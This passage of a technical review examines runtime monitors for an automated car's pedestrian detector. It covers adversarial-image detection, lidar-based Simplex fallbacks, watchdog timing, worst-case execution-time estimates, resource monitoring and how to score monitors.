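| O-PGD | 26 | 62 | 99 | 89 | 100 |

Klingner and colleagues say the method reliably detects all alterations from strength 8 upwards, but the KITTI results contradict this. At strength 1, the monitor flagged about 6% of altered KITTI images, hardly more than the 5% of unaltered ones. They acknowledge that weak PGD attacks can severely mislead the network without triggering an alarm.

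They also tested an attacker who knows how the monitor works and tries to keep the edges consistent. The detection rates barely changed. They conclude that such an attacker cannot fool the monitor, but one attack with two settings is not enough to show this. A different attack might better balance misleading the network with keeping the edges consistent.

The check takes almost no time, but the whole system ran at 20 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, and the running example needs 30. With false alarms on 5% of frames, the car would also need further confirmation before acting on an alarm. Because the monitor compares whole images, it may miss a small sticker that hides one pedestrian. The researchers suggest checking parts of the image separately. To use this method with a detector that draws only boxes, an engineer would need to add outputs for depth or segmentation.

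### Checking which pixels influenced the output

An attribution check tests whether the detector had a sensible basis for detecting a person. The monitor calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the "pedestrian" score. This produces a saliency map, like the one Koutsoukos proposed for input monitors. A simple measure is the share of the total influence that comes from pixels inside the person's bounding box. If this share is normally around 80% but falls to 15% for one detection, the detector may be responding to something outside the box, such as a zebra crossing, instead of a person.

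Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares each saliency map with typical maps for the same class in the training data. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, a 2023 system for traffic signs combines saliency maps with confidence scores and perturbation checks. Neither survey reports how often saliency maps alone reveal an error, so they offer little basis for relying on such maps in a car.

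False alarms are likely when legitimate evidence lies outside the box. For example, a detector may recognise a partly hidden person from the bicycle they are pushing, most of which is outside the box. The calculation also needs a backward pass through the network for each detection, so eight people require eight passes unless the monitor selects only those in the car's path. If the detector misses a person, the monitor has no detection to trace back through the network.

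### Comparing the output with a second camera or lidar

A second camera can reveal people whom the detector missed in the first camera's image. *Failing to Learn* (2017), by Ramanagopal and colleagues, uses the fact that detectors often fail to find the same object in two nearly identical pictures. For two cameras mounted side by side, an object's horizontal position differs between the pictures by

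d = f × B / Z

pixels, where f and Z are the focal length and distance from the size rule, and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and cameras half a metre apart, a person 20 metres away appears 25 pixels further left in the right-hand picture.

The method calculates this difference across the image and uses it to transfer each box from one picture to the other. If the second picture has no matching box, the detector has either missed a person there or falsely detected one in the first picture. A classifier then predicts which disagreements are real errors. A person standing at the edge of a parked van can cause a harmless disagreement, because only one camera may have a clear view of them.

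The benefit depends on how often the detector misses the same person in both pictures. Suppose it misses a person in 7% of pictures. If the misses were independent, the detector would find 93% of the people it missed in the first picture when it processed the second. If it missed 80% of those people again, the check would reveal only 20% of them. Running the detector on both pictures doubles the computing work.

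Lidar provides a different kind of evidence because it measures distance directly. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Zhou and colleagues that compares the geometry of lidar points with a segmentation map to estimate the map's accuracy while the car is driving. For example, points on pixels labelled "road" should lie close to the ground. If 25 of 40 points in that area are between 0.3 and 1.7 metres above the ground, the network has labelled an object as road.

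For this comparison, the engineer must know exactly how the two sensors are aligned. An alignment error of half a degree moves a lidar point 35 centimetres sideways at 40 metres, enough to place most of a person's points on the background. The same survey mentions a separate monitor that detects poor camera alignment using motion sensors. The readings must also come from the same moment, because a car moving at 50 km/h travels 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

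### Perception Simplex

If a second neural network interprets the lidar data, it needs a monitor too. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a conventional lidar algorithm whose limits can be calculated. It focuses on missed obstacles because these recur in fatal crashes involving automated driving. In three of the four crashes with public investigation reports, the vehicle failed to detect a lorry or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the Tempe crash described earlier.

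The algorithm, Depth Clustering, examines lidar points in vertical columns, starting with a point on the road. For each pair of neighbouring points, it calculates the angle

α = arctan(Δz / Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx is the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road the angle is close to zero. If the next point is 0.3 metres higher and 0.5 metres further away, the angle is 31 degrees. A change of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle. On an embedded computer, the algorithm processed about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds using one processor core, so it does not have to compete with the detector for the graphics processor.

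From the spacing of the laser beams, the researchers derived how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance. The car also needs enough room to stop. If it has a distance D to stop in, reacts after L seconds and brakes with deceleration a, its highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Below this speed, the lidar software compares the obstacles it detects with those the network detects. If the network has missed one that the car could hit, the software applies the brakes.

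For the simulated car, the calculation gave a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h, for an obstacle 0.75 metres tall. This implies a stopping distance of only about 21 metres. The lidar has a range of 100 metres, but its beams spread too far apart to guarantee detecting such a low obstacle from farther away. The speed limit would be higher for an upright adult and lower for someone lying on the road.

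The limit also assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the paper's worst-case processing times add up to about 48 milliseconds. Adding 100 milliseconds for a lidar that scans ten times a second and 200 milliseconds for the brakes in the running example would reduce the limit to about 55 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's driving dataset. It found 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, according to an automatic comparison. They examined the other 163 by hand and counted none as missed, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into several parts. Many of the labels show the same obstacle in successive frames, so the test covers far fewer than 7,565 independent cases.

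They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stopped vehicle. When they made the network miss the vehicle, Perception Simplex performed as well as a car that braked from the start, as long as it stayed below the speed limit. Above the limit, it had more collisions.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The obstacle must be stationary or moving away. A person standing in the lane qualifies, but someone stepping into it does not. The software would still brake for them, without a guarantee of stopping in time.
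- The laser beams must return. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze reduces the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In the simulated car, haze would lower the speed limit to about 44 km/h. Dense fog would cut the range to 1 metre, less than the 3.9 metres to the first point on the road, so the guarantee would no longer apply at any speed.
- The later processing steps must not discard the obstacle. The proof covers how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, but not how it filters noise and groups points.

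The paper gives no false alarm rate. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, brief false detections caused some extra braking but hardly affected the car's speed.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can brake for an obstacle beside the car's lane because it has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the lidar software use the neural network's lane boundaries. The software then brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those further away.

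Safety engineers usually keep unverified outputs out of a safety mechanism. The paper permits an unverified output if the function that produces it and the function being monitored do not depend on each other's outputs. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector does not use the lane boundaries. The lidar software may not use any output that feeds into the obstacle detector, since an error in that output could disable both the detector and its monitor. The original guarantee still holds as long as only obstacle detection fails.

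Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes an unsafe action 10% of the time, an unmonitored obstacle error does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the lidar software 40% of the time. With both errors present, the paper's formulas give an unsafe action in 10% of cases for Perception Simplex, 28% for Synergistic Simplex and 55% for the network alone. Low sun could cause both errors by hiding the lane markings and a pedestrian. Perception Simplex would still brake, but Synergistic Simplex might place the pedestrian in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

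The researchers tested each design ten times in the CARLA simulator with a stationary obstacle that the network missed. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and stopped every time with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but the car finished the route in only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and in seven with Synergistic Simplex.

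Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence of safety, because a system that crashed in a quarter of such runs would pass all ten about 6% of the time. The tests also took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and the sensors and lane detection were assumed to work correctly.

Synergistic Simplex can also send the location of a missed obstacle to the route planner, so the car can steer around it instead of stopping. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

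### Shared failures and class labels

A second source is useful only if it works when the first one fails. Using different sensors reduces the number of shared causes of failure but does not eliminate them.

| Second source | Errors it can reveal | When it may fail together with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera, same detector | Cracked lens, occasional misses | Fog, darkness, unfamiliar clothing |
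| Lidar with a geometric algorithm | People the network misses because of clothing, glare or darkness | Fog, heavy rain, spray |
| Radar | People the network misses in fog or darkness | A faint echo from a person close to a parked car |

None of these sensors can detect a person completely hidden behind a van. A fault in a shared power supply, clock or computer can disable both sources at once. Perception Simplex assumes that all messages between its parts arrive intact and on time, so an engineer must check their timing separately.

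Even a working lidar cannot confirm that an object is a pedestrian, because it measures shape and position, and a shop mannequin can match a person in both. These measurements can rule out some labels, such as "pedestrian" for a six-metre object, but they still leave many possible labels. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification.

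Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out class labels, since the car only needs to know which parts of the road are occupied to avoid a collision. That suits an automated car that should stop for any solid obstacle, but SMIRK must not brake for a traffic cone. In the running example, a lidar obstacle without a matching box could therefore justify gentle braking, while hard braking would require evidence that the obstacle is a person.

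## Monitoring timing and resource usage

The lidar comparison and the temporal rules depend on results arriving on time, which timing monitors check. These monitors need no information about the street, so they can detect a crashed or overloaded detector even if its last bounding boxes looked normal. Resource monitors track the memory, processors, temperature and power that the detector depends on, and can sometimes raise an alarm before a result is late.

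### Three watchdog checks

A watchdog can check whether the detector is still running, whether it finishes by its deadline and whether its steps run in the right order. In AUTOSAR, a software standard that many carmakers use, these checks are called alive, deadline and logical supervision.

For the alive check, the detector sends the watchdog a short message, called a heartbeat, after every frame. The watchdog raises an alarm if none arrives for 100 milliseconds. The detector should send the heartbeat only after it has delivered its boxes. If a separate part of the program sends it, heartbeats can continue even when the part that runs the network has hung. False alarms are most likely at start-up, because loading the weights can take several seconds. The watchdog therefore needs a longer limit until the detector has finished its first frame.

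The deadline check compares the age of the boxes with a limit. In the running example, the network normally takes 30 milliseconds and the time budget has 70 to spare, so boxes more than 100 milliseconds old are too late. The watchdog should count from the camera's exposure, because a watchdog that timed only the network would accept some boxes that are too late. For example, a frame that is 45 milliseconds old still passes the input check, but if the network then takes 60 milliseconds, its boxes are 105 milliseconds old.

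For the order check, each step reports its number and the frame number to the watchdog. The detector might receive a frame (1), resize it (2), run the network (3), post-process the results (4) and send the boxes (5). If a faulty software update makes the detector skip resizing, the watchdog receives 1-3-4-5 and raises an alarm. It would also raise one if the detector took a harmless shortcut, such as skipping step 4 when the network finds no candidates, so the engineer has to list every permitted sequence.

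One ordering fault is harder to find because every step still reports in the right order. The main processor usually starts the network on the graphics processor and continues with other work. If the program does not wait for the results, post-processing reads those of the previous frame. To detect this, the graphics processor can write the frame number next to its results as its last operation, and step 4 can compare that number with the current frame's.

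A watchdog that shares the detector's operating system may slow down in the same overload. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues therefore place the watchdog in a separate, better protected part of the computer. It switches to a simpler controller when outputs are late or missing.

### When a correct answer is too late

Biondi and colleagues note that a late control command, such as one to brake, can be useless or even dangerous. If the bounding boxes are 200 milliseconds old, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second has moved a metre since the camera took the image and may have entered or left the car's path. The braking software can use the time of the image to correct for the car's own motion, but not for a person who has stepped onto the road since then.

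Small delays can also accumulate. Suppose the detector takes 36 milliseconds to process each frame instead of 30. A new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, so each frame waits 2.7 milliseconds longer than the one before. Within a second, the boxes are more than 100 milliseconds old. The detector can prevent this buildup by discarding waiting frames and always processing the newest one. It then delivers about 28 results per second, none more than about 70 milliseconds old.

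### Why inference time varies

A network with fixed weights can vary widely in running time, even though it performs much the same arithmetic on every frame. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, measured seven networks used for driving. They ran most of their tests on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer with the same chip as one of Nvidia's car computers. The range in the table is the difference between the longest and shortest times.

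| Network | Task | Average (ms) | Range (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD MobileNetv2 | Object detection | 144 | 70 |
| YOLOv3 | Object detection | 173 | 57 |
| Mask R-CNN | Object detection | 266 | 104 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 413 | 128 |
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 149 | 19 |
| PINet | Lane detection | 127 | 263 |
| LaneNet | Lane detection | 82 | 282 |

None of these networks could process 30 frames per second on that computer. Newer hardware and more compact number formats are much faster, so the absolute times are out of date, but the causes of the variation still apply.

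**Detected objects.** Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN do more work when the first stage proposes more objects. In the tests, post-processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of detected objects, so a two-stage pedestrian detector would tend to be slowest in a crowd. For YOLOv3, a single-stage detector, the correlation was only 0.43, and total time hardly differed between city streets, residential areas and open roads.

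Post-processing that compares every pair of candidate boxes also slows down quickly as the number of boxes grows. 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. Keeping only the 300 highest-scoring candidates limits the work to 44,850 comparisons, but it may discard the box around a faint pedestrian. Attackers can construct inputs that slow inference, which is another reason to set such a limit.

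A shorter processing time can be a sign that a detector is missing objects. When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to street images, Faster R-CNN's average time fell from 321 milliseconds in dry conditions to 309 in the heaviest rain. The network proposed and detected fewer objects, although the streets contained just as many.

Copying images between programs takes time. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels occupies 6.2 megabytes, and ROS, a widely used set of software tools for robots, copies it for each program that needs it, one after another. The newer ROS 2 avoids some copying but had to split large frames into pieces of at most 64 kilobytes, about 95 per frame. In tests, delays varied more as the number of receiving programs rose from one to eight. ROS 2 was faster than the older version for small images but slower for large ones.

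Competition from another network had a larger effect on YOLOv3, raising the standard deviation of its running time from 2% to about 15% of the average. Giving YOLOv3 the highest priority on the main processor reduced this to 14% at best. PINet's variation was already above 30% and hardly changed.

Giving a detector high priority on the main processor does not help if the graphics processor cannot interrupt a job it has started. If another network has just begun a 25-millisecond job, a detector that normally takes 30 milliseconds may take 55. Splitting the other network's work into 2-millisecond pieces would reduce the wait to about 2 milliseconds, if the detector runs next.

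A hot processor lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. If the clock slows by 20%, a 30-millisecond network limited by arithmetic takes 30/0.8 = 37.5 milliseconds, and the detector can no longer process every frame. Liu and colleagues excluded this effect from their detailed tests by fixing the clock at its highest speed. They also closed all other user programs, so timing could vary more in a car than in their single-network tests.

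### Setting a deadline from measurements

Suppose an engineer finds that 1 inference in 10,000 takes longer than 33 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second the detector processes 108,000 frames an hour, so about 11 of them are late:

108,000 × 1/10,000 = 10.8.

A watchdog set to 33 milliseconds would raise 11 alarms an hour, mostly for boxes that were a millisecond or two late and still usable. The requirements table allows one false alarm in 10 hours. The time budget permits a longer deadline. If a frame may be up to 50 milliseconds old when the network starts, and its boxes may be up to 100 milliseconds old when they arrive, the network and post-processing have 50 milliseconds to run.

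The simplest way to test this limit is to record many running times and count how many exceed 50 milliseconds. One late frame in 10 hours is one in 1.08 million frames. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the engineer needs about 3.2 million independent frames with none late, which takes 30 hours of driving. The required number of frames is inversely proportional to the permitted rate, so a limit of one in a billion would take about 28,000 hours.

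Engineers often set the deadline to the longest observed execution time, which can waste capacity. In Liu and colleagues' LaneNet example, this deadline would be about 340 milliseconds, although more than 95% of runs finished in under 160. A later run could also take longer than any recorded run.

### Probabilistic worst-case execution time

A worst-case execution time is an upper limit on how long a program takes to run. For simple processors, engineers can calculate it from the program and the hardware. This is rarely practical for a network on a graphics processor, so they may instead estimate a probabilistic worst-case execution time, which the program exceeds with no more than a stated probability. To do this, they fit a curve to the longest measured times and extend it to times too rare to measure.

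For example, the engineer might record 10 million frames and keep the 1,000 or so that took longer than u = 33 milliseconds. If the excess follows an exponential distribution with an average of β = 2 milliseconds, the chance that a run takes longer than t is

P(T > t) = P(T > u) × e^(−(t−u)/β).

For one late frame in 1.08 million, this gives

t = 33 + 2 × ln(0.0001 × 1,080,000) = 42.4 milliseconds.

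The result depends strongly on the shape of the curve. A more general formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, has an extra parameter ξ, which slows the fall of the curve when it is positive:

P(T > t) = P(T > u) × (1 + ξ(t−u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

The next table compares three curves in which 1 run in 10,000 takes longer than 33 milliseconds. The bell curve has an average of 30 milliseconds, and the other two use β = 2.

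| Assumed curve | Exceeded once in 1.08 million frames | Exceeded once in a billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 34 ms | 35 ms |
| Exponential | 42 ms | 56 ms |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 0.2 | 49 ms | 123 ms |

All three curves support the 50-millisecond deadline at a rate of one late frame in 10 hours, but at one in a billion their estimates differ by almost 90 milliseconds. Earlier research on mobile devices found that inference times roughly followed a bell curve, but Liu and colleagues warn that such statistical approaches work poorly when the times vary greatly.

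The estimate also assumes that the recorded drives include the highest computer temperature, the busiest street and the heaviest competing load the car will meet. It assumes that the software stays the same, because an update can change the distribution. The standard calculation treats long times as independent of one another, but an overheated processor can delay hundreds of frames in a row. A rate of 11 late frames an hour could therefore mean one every few minutes, which a tracker can fill in, or a burst of 110 every 10 hours, which would leave the car without current boxes for over three seconds.

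Finally, the curve must describe every cause of delay. If a graphics driver restarts once in 50 million frames and adds 500 milliseconds, a 10-million-frame recording will probably contain no example, and a curve fitted to the other times will not predict the delay. Researchers are still working on related problems. The European Commission's CORDIS page for the research project *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists a 2025 paper on detecting small, separate groups of values among the longest running times and another on estimating times when testing is limited.

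### Resource signals

A deadline check reports a delay after it has happened. Resource signals may reveal the cause earlier, but they differ greatly in how much warning they give. The warning times in the table are rough estimates for the running example.

| Signal | Fault it can indicate | Warning before a missed deadline | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory use | Leak, or a program that never deletes old frames | Minutes to days | Temporary store that fills once and then stops growing |
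| Main-processor load | Program stuck in a loop, too many tasks | None to a few frames | Short peaks at start-up |
| Graphics-processor load | Another network competing with the detector | None to a few frames | The detector's own normal load |
| Hardware performance counters | Competition for fast memory, unusual path through the program | None to a few frames | Crowded street, software update |
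| Memory error counters | Failing memory chip | Hours to weeks, or none | Isolated bit flip that the memory has already corrected |
| Temperature | Blocked fan or failed cooling | Seconds to minutes | Car that has been standing in the sun and is cooling down |
| Power | Failing supply, or a power limit that slows the clock | None to a few seconds | Normal changes in workload |

Memory leaks give the longest warning before failure. At 30 frames per second, a detector that fails to release 100 kilobytes after each frame loses 3 megabytes per second and uses up 4 gigabytes of free memory in about 22 minutes. At 1 kilobyte per frame, this takes about 37 hours, so a short test drive would not reveal the leak. A monitor can estimate the time remaining by dividing free memory by the recent growth rate of memory use, and raise an alarm when the estimate falls below, say, 10 minutes. It should require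 steady growth over several minutes, because memory use can briefly grow as fast when a map loads.

The same calculation works for temperature. If the processor is at 80 °C, warms by 0.1 °C per second and slows down at 95 °C, the detector has 150 seconds left at full speed. Stopping less important programs during that time may prevent the slowdown.

Processor load is harder to interpret. The detector keeps the graphics processor busy for 30 of every 33 milliseconds, so a load of 90% is normal. It is more informative to measure how long each frame waits before the graphics processor starts on it. If the wait rises from 1 millisecond to 15, another program is competing with the detector.

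Hardware performance counters are circuits in a processor that count events such as completed instructions and cache misses. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a miss means the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. If misses double while the number of instructions stays the same, another program is probably displacing the detector's data from the cache. If both rise together, the detector may have more people to process.

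Memory error counters mainly indicate a risk of wrong results. A memory chip that corrects an isolated bit flip is working as intended, but repeated corrections at the same address suggest permanent damage. An error that the chip cannot correct may stop the program immediately, without earlier warning.

The engineer also has to check how often each signal is updated. In *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021) read 104 indicators from an Nvidia workstation graphics processor using the manufacturer's standard tool. General status and load were available about every 30 milliseconds, but clock information and the list of running programs were available only about once a second. A monitor that relies on that list may detect a competing program only after 30 frames. Most indicators were empty or never changed in the experiments,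 and the researchers kept 12.

Resource alarms usually occur while the bounding boxes are still correct and on time, so they would count as false alarms under the definition for outputs. They are better used to reduce other workloads or request maintenance than to change how the car drives.

### Budgets that prevent interference

A monitor can detect that an entertainment program is slowing the detector, but the scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which program runs next, can prevent the slowdown. It can pause the entertainment program whenever it has used 5 milliseconds of processor time within a 33-millisecond period.

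If several tasks share one processor core, the budgets must fit together. When the scheduler always runs the task with the earliest deadline and can interrupt tasks at any point, all the tasks meet their deadlines if

Σ C_i / T_i ≤ 1,

where C_i is the longest processor time task i needs and T_i is the time between its starts. The deadline of each task here is its next start. Suppose preparing frames and boxes takes 12 milliseconds out of every 33, monitoring takes 6 and entertainment 5. The sum is 23/33, or 70%, so all three fit.

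The calculation fails if C_i is too low. Liu and colleagues tested Linux's deadline scheduler with deadlines based on either the average or the longest observed time. They write that average-based deadlines led to much less variation, but their table shows more variation in all four tests. With deadlines based on the longest time, YOLOv3's standard deviation was 13% of its average when it ran alone, compared with 2% under ordinary scheduling. They suggest this happens because the scheduler lets a task continue after its deadline. An engineer should therefore measure a scheduler's effect before relying on it.

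A hypervisor provides stronger separation. It is a layer of software beneath the operating systems that divides one computer into isolated parts. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a hypervisor called CLARE on an embedded AMD chip. One part runs Linux and the neural networks, and the other runs the safety monitor and a simple backup controller. If Linux delays the networks past a deadline, the safety monitor can switch to the backup.

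Both parts still share memory, so the hypervisor limits interference there as well. It reserves sections of the cache for each part, which prevents Linux from displacing the safety monitor's data. It also limits each part's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can transfer in a given time. For example, Linux might be limited to 15 megabytes per millisecond, or about 234,000 transfers of 64 bytes. A hardware counter would count the transfers, and the hypervisor would pause Linux when it reached the limit.

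Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a motorised pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and lidar. They report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned component. They also note that communication between the two parts adds a delay, which engineers must measure and account for in the design.

These budgets protect the safety monitor better than they protect the detector. If the detector and two other networks run under Linux, they can still delay one another on the graphics processor. Biondi and colleagues propose an additional program that schedules the networks and guarantees a limit on their response times. The engineer can use that limit to set the watchdog's deadline. Their hypervisor also has a health monitor that tests memory and connected devices and transfers control to the protected part if Linux crashes.

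### Detecting manipulated inputs from hardware signals

Resource usage may also indicate what the network is processing. A manipulated image activates different neurons from an ordinary one, which can slightly change memory traffic and power consumption. A monitor could detect manipulation from these changes without access to the network's activations, which would be useful when the supplier keeps the network's design secret.

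In *AdvHunter* (2024), Alam and Maniatakos use hardware performance counters for this. Their method describes normal readings with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of several bell curves:

p(x) = Σ w_k × N(x; μ_k, Σ_k),

where x is the list of counter readings and each bell curve N has a weight w_k, a mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k. If ordinary images of pedestrians usually cause around 50,000 or 60,000 cache misses, the model can place a curve at each value. A reading of 55,000 may then be improbable, although it equals the overall average.

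*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) cites an accuracy of 98.74% for *AdvHunter* but classifies it as hardware-dependent, so an engineer would have to rebuild the model of normal readings for each type of computer. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms in one number. If the method were wrong equally often on manipulated and ordinary images, it would raise about 1,360 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second.

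Zoppi and Ceccarelli tried the idea with the 12 indicators from the graphics processor. They tested 14 attacks on 12 image classifiers and trained the monitor on labelled examples of ordinary and manipulated images. Half of the test data came from manipulated images, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With all attacks combined, accuracy reached 81% for one network that recognises handwritten digits, but only about 67% for networks trained on small colour photographs. The monitor did better when it had to detect one known attack at a time, with accuracy ranging from below 60% to above 90%.

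The researchers attribute the weaker results on photographs to the larger size of those networks, which is discouraging for a pedestrian detector. The monitor also detected unsuccessful attacks about as well as successful ones, so an alarm did not mean the network's answer was wrong. Because it took readings only every 30 milliseconds, it could not detect a few manipulated images scattered among ordinary ones. The method would be better suited to detecting a sticker that stays in the camera's view for many frames, but the researchers did not test one on a road.

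Paul and Zuzak measure power much more finely. They placed a small resistor in the power supply of two microcontrollers (simple, low-power computers) and recorded 5,000 voltage samples while each network ran its last layer. Their monitor compares the recording with a typical one for the class the network predicted. A statistical test then converts the difference into a p-value, and the monitor raises an alarm if that value is below 0.00001.

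In 318,400 tests with three small networks, the monitor missed 40 manipulated inputs and raised no false alarms. Running the check on the microcontroller added about 1.6 milliseconds to the inference time of 0.96 milliseconds. Sending the data to a separate microcontroller for analysis was calculated to take 13 milliseconds in total over a fast connection and 871 milliseconds over a slow one.

These results are impressive, but the networks recognised digits, small photographs and spoken commands. A car's computer runs many programs at once, and their power consumption would obscure the signal. The test is also too small to establish a very low false alarm rate. If half of the inputs were ordinary, zero false alarms would still be consistent with a rate of about one in 53,000, or two an hour at 30 frames per second.

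Paul and Zuzak also simulated an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and weakens the manipulation until the alarm stops. In 500 attempts per attack, none of the resulting inputs both fooled the network and avoided an alarm. However, this attacker only weakened existing attacks, and one who designed images to imitate normal power consumption might do better.

### The monitors' own load

The monitors compete with the detector for the same computer's resources. The table adds up the GPU time for some of the checks described earlier. The times come from different computers, so the total is only a rough guide.

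| Work for one frame | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | 30.0 |
| Input monitor that measures distance from a central point | 2.0 |
| Boxes around activation values | 0.3 |
| Activation quantiles for memory faults | 0.1 |
| Second run on a small part of the image | 3.0 |
| Total | 35.4 |

The full set does not fit in the 33.3 milliseconds between frames. Without the second run, the total is 32.4 milliseconds, or 97% of the available time. Doing the second run only when the car is about to brake reduces the average load, but the extra load then comes when delay matters most. If the car needed the second run for 15 frames in a row, the boxes for the last frame would arrive about 31 milliseconds later than if the full set took exactly 33.3 milliseconds. The engineer could instead run the input monitor on every other frame, since unfamiliar surroundings usually last longer than one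 frame.

Other checks can run on the main processor, if it has time. The lidar algorithm described earlier takes 40 milliseconds per scan on one core. A checksum of all the weights takes 20 milliseconds, but the computer can spread it over 20 frames at 1 millisecond each. Detecting a damaged weight could then take up to 700 milliseconds, which exceeds the 400-millisecond limit in the requirements table. Spreading the checksum over five frames would take 4 milliseconds per frame and detect the damage within about 170 milliseconds. The brakes need another 200 milliseconds, which leaves 30 for everything else. Running a faster check alongside the checksum, such as the activation-limit check, would catch the most severe faults sooner.

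Biondi and colleagues propose a monitor that simulates the vehicle's near future to predict dangerous commands. It needs a second copy of the neural-network controller and may have to simulate several possible futures. They treat it as optional because it requires much more computing power and energy.

A monitor can also cause delay if the car has to wait for its result. Paul and Zuzak describe two ways to run their check. The computer can hold the network's answer until the check finishes, which adds the monitor's running time to every response, or it can release the answer at once and check it in parallel, in which case the car may briefly act on a wrong answer. For the pedestrian detector, a 2-millisecond check could run before the boxes are released. The 40-millisecond lidar check would have to run in parallel, because running it first would use more than half of the 70 milliseconds left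 in the time budget.

The engineer should measure the detector's running times with every monitor switched on, because a deadline based on the detector alone would be too short. Each monitor also needs its own heartbeat, since a crashed monitor raises no alarms and would otherwise look like one that has found nothing wrong.

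## Measuring coverage and false alarms

Engineers test a monitor by comparing its alarms with a list of the moments when it should have raised one. The results depend on how they make that list, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it.

### What counts as a correct alarm

Some researchers count an alarm as correct if the input is unlike the training data, while others count it as correct if the network's output is wrong. The same monitor can be scored either way by changing which test images are labelled as needing an alarm. Guérin and colleagues call the second approach out-of-model-scope detection and argue that testers should always use it.

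Their first argument is that "unlike the training data" has no clear boundary. In their brightening experiment, the classifier still got 80% of the moderately brightened photographs right, and no rule determines whether such images count as unfamiliar. They also cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be familiar. A label, by contrast, can be used to check whether an output is wrong.

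They then tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would work as a monitor. They could simulate one because they knew which source each test image came from. In most of the 18 tests with unknown classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, and it also rejected many correct answers.

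The choice of target also changed which monitor looked best. Among six monitors, the box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images.

A detector's measured error rate applies only to scenes like those in its test set. If the test set has no flooded streets, a correct detection in one flooded street is little evidence that the detector will be right in the next. This is why the joint report by EASA and Daedalean treats a familiar input as a prerequisite for any performance guarantee.

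Labels are also unavailable while a vehicle is driving. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and note that engineers use shifts in the input data as a substitute for measuring performance directly. The lack of labels is a reason to watch for unfamiliar inputs while driving, but a weaker reason to score monitors on detecting those inputs in a test, where labels are available.

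Dario and colleagues propose keeping both targets and assigning them to different monitors. A monitor that examines only the input should look for unfamiliar data, and one that reads activations or outputs should always be scored on how well it detects the network's errors. An alarm from the input alone means that the scene is unusual, while an alarm from the activations could also mean that the network has misread an ordinary scene. They add a third type of monitor, which checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For their runway detector, this monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits.

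An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 frames show snow, which was absent from the training data. The pedestrian detector is wrong in 200 of the snowy frames and in 180 of the 9,000 others. An input monitor flags 950 snowy frames and 90 others, and within each group it is no more likely to flag a frame with a wrong output than one with a correct output.

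| Target | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 91% |
| Wrong output | 192 of 380 (51%) | 848 of 9,620 (8.8%) | 18% |

The monitor recognises snow very well but is mediocre at recognising errors. For the pedestrian detector, what a monitor should be scored on depends on the response it triggers. When an input is unfamiliar, the requirements table requires radar agreement before hard braking, so the input monitor's purpose is to recognise snow. A monitor that discards boxes or starts braking should be scored on wrong outputs, because the car acts as if the detector were wrong. For these monitors, Guérin and colleagues have the stronger argument. I would also want the input monitor's error score, since it shows how much the snow alarm contributes to safety.

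What a monitor is meant to detect can also affect how engineers build it. If it should detect the network's errors, it makes little sense to give it those errors as examples of normal behaviour. Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting a box monitor. Its average detection rate rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

### Rates and the effect of rare errors

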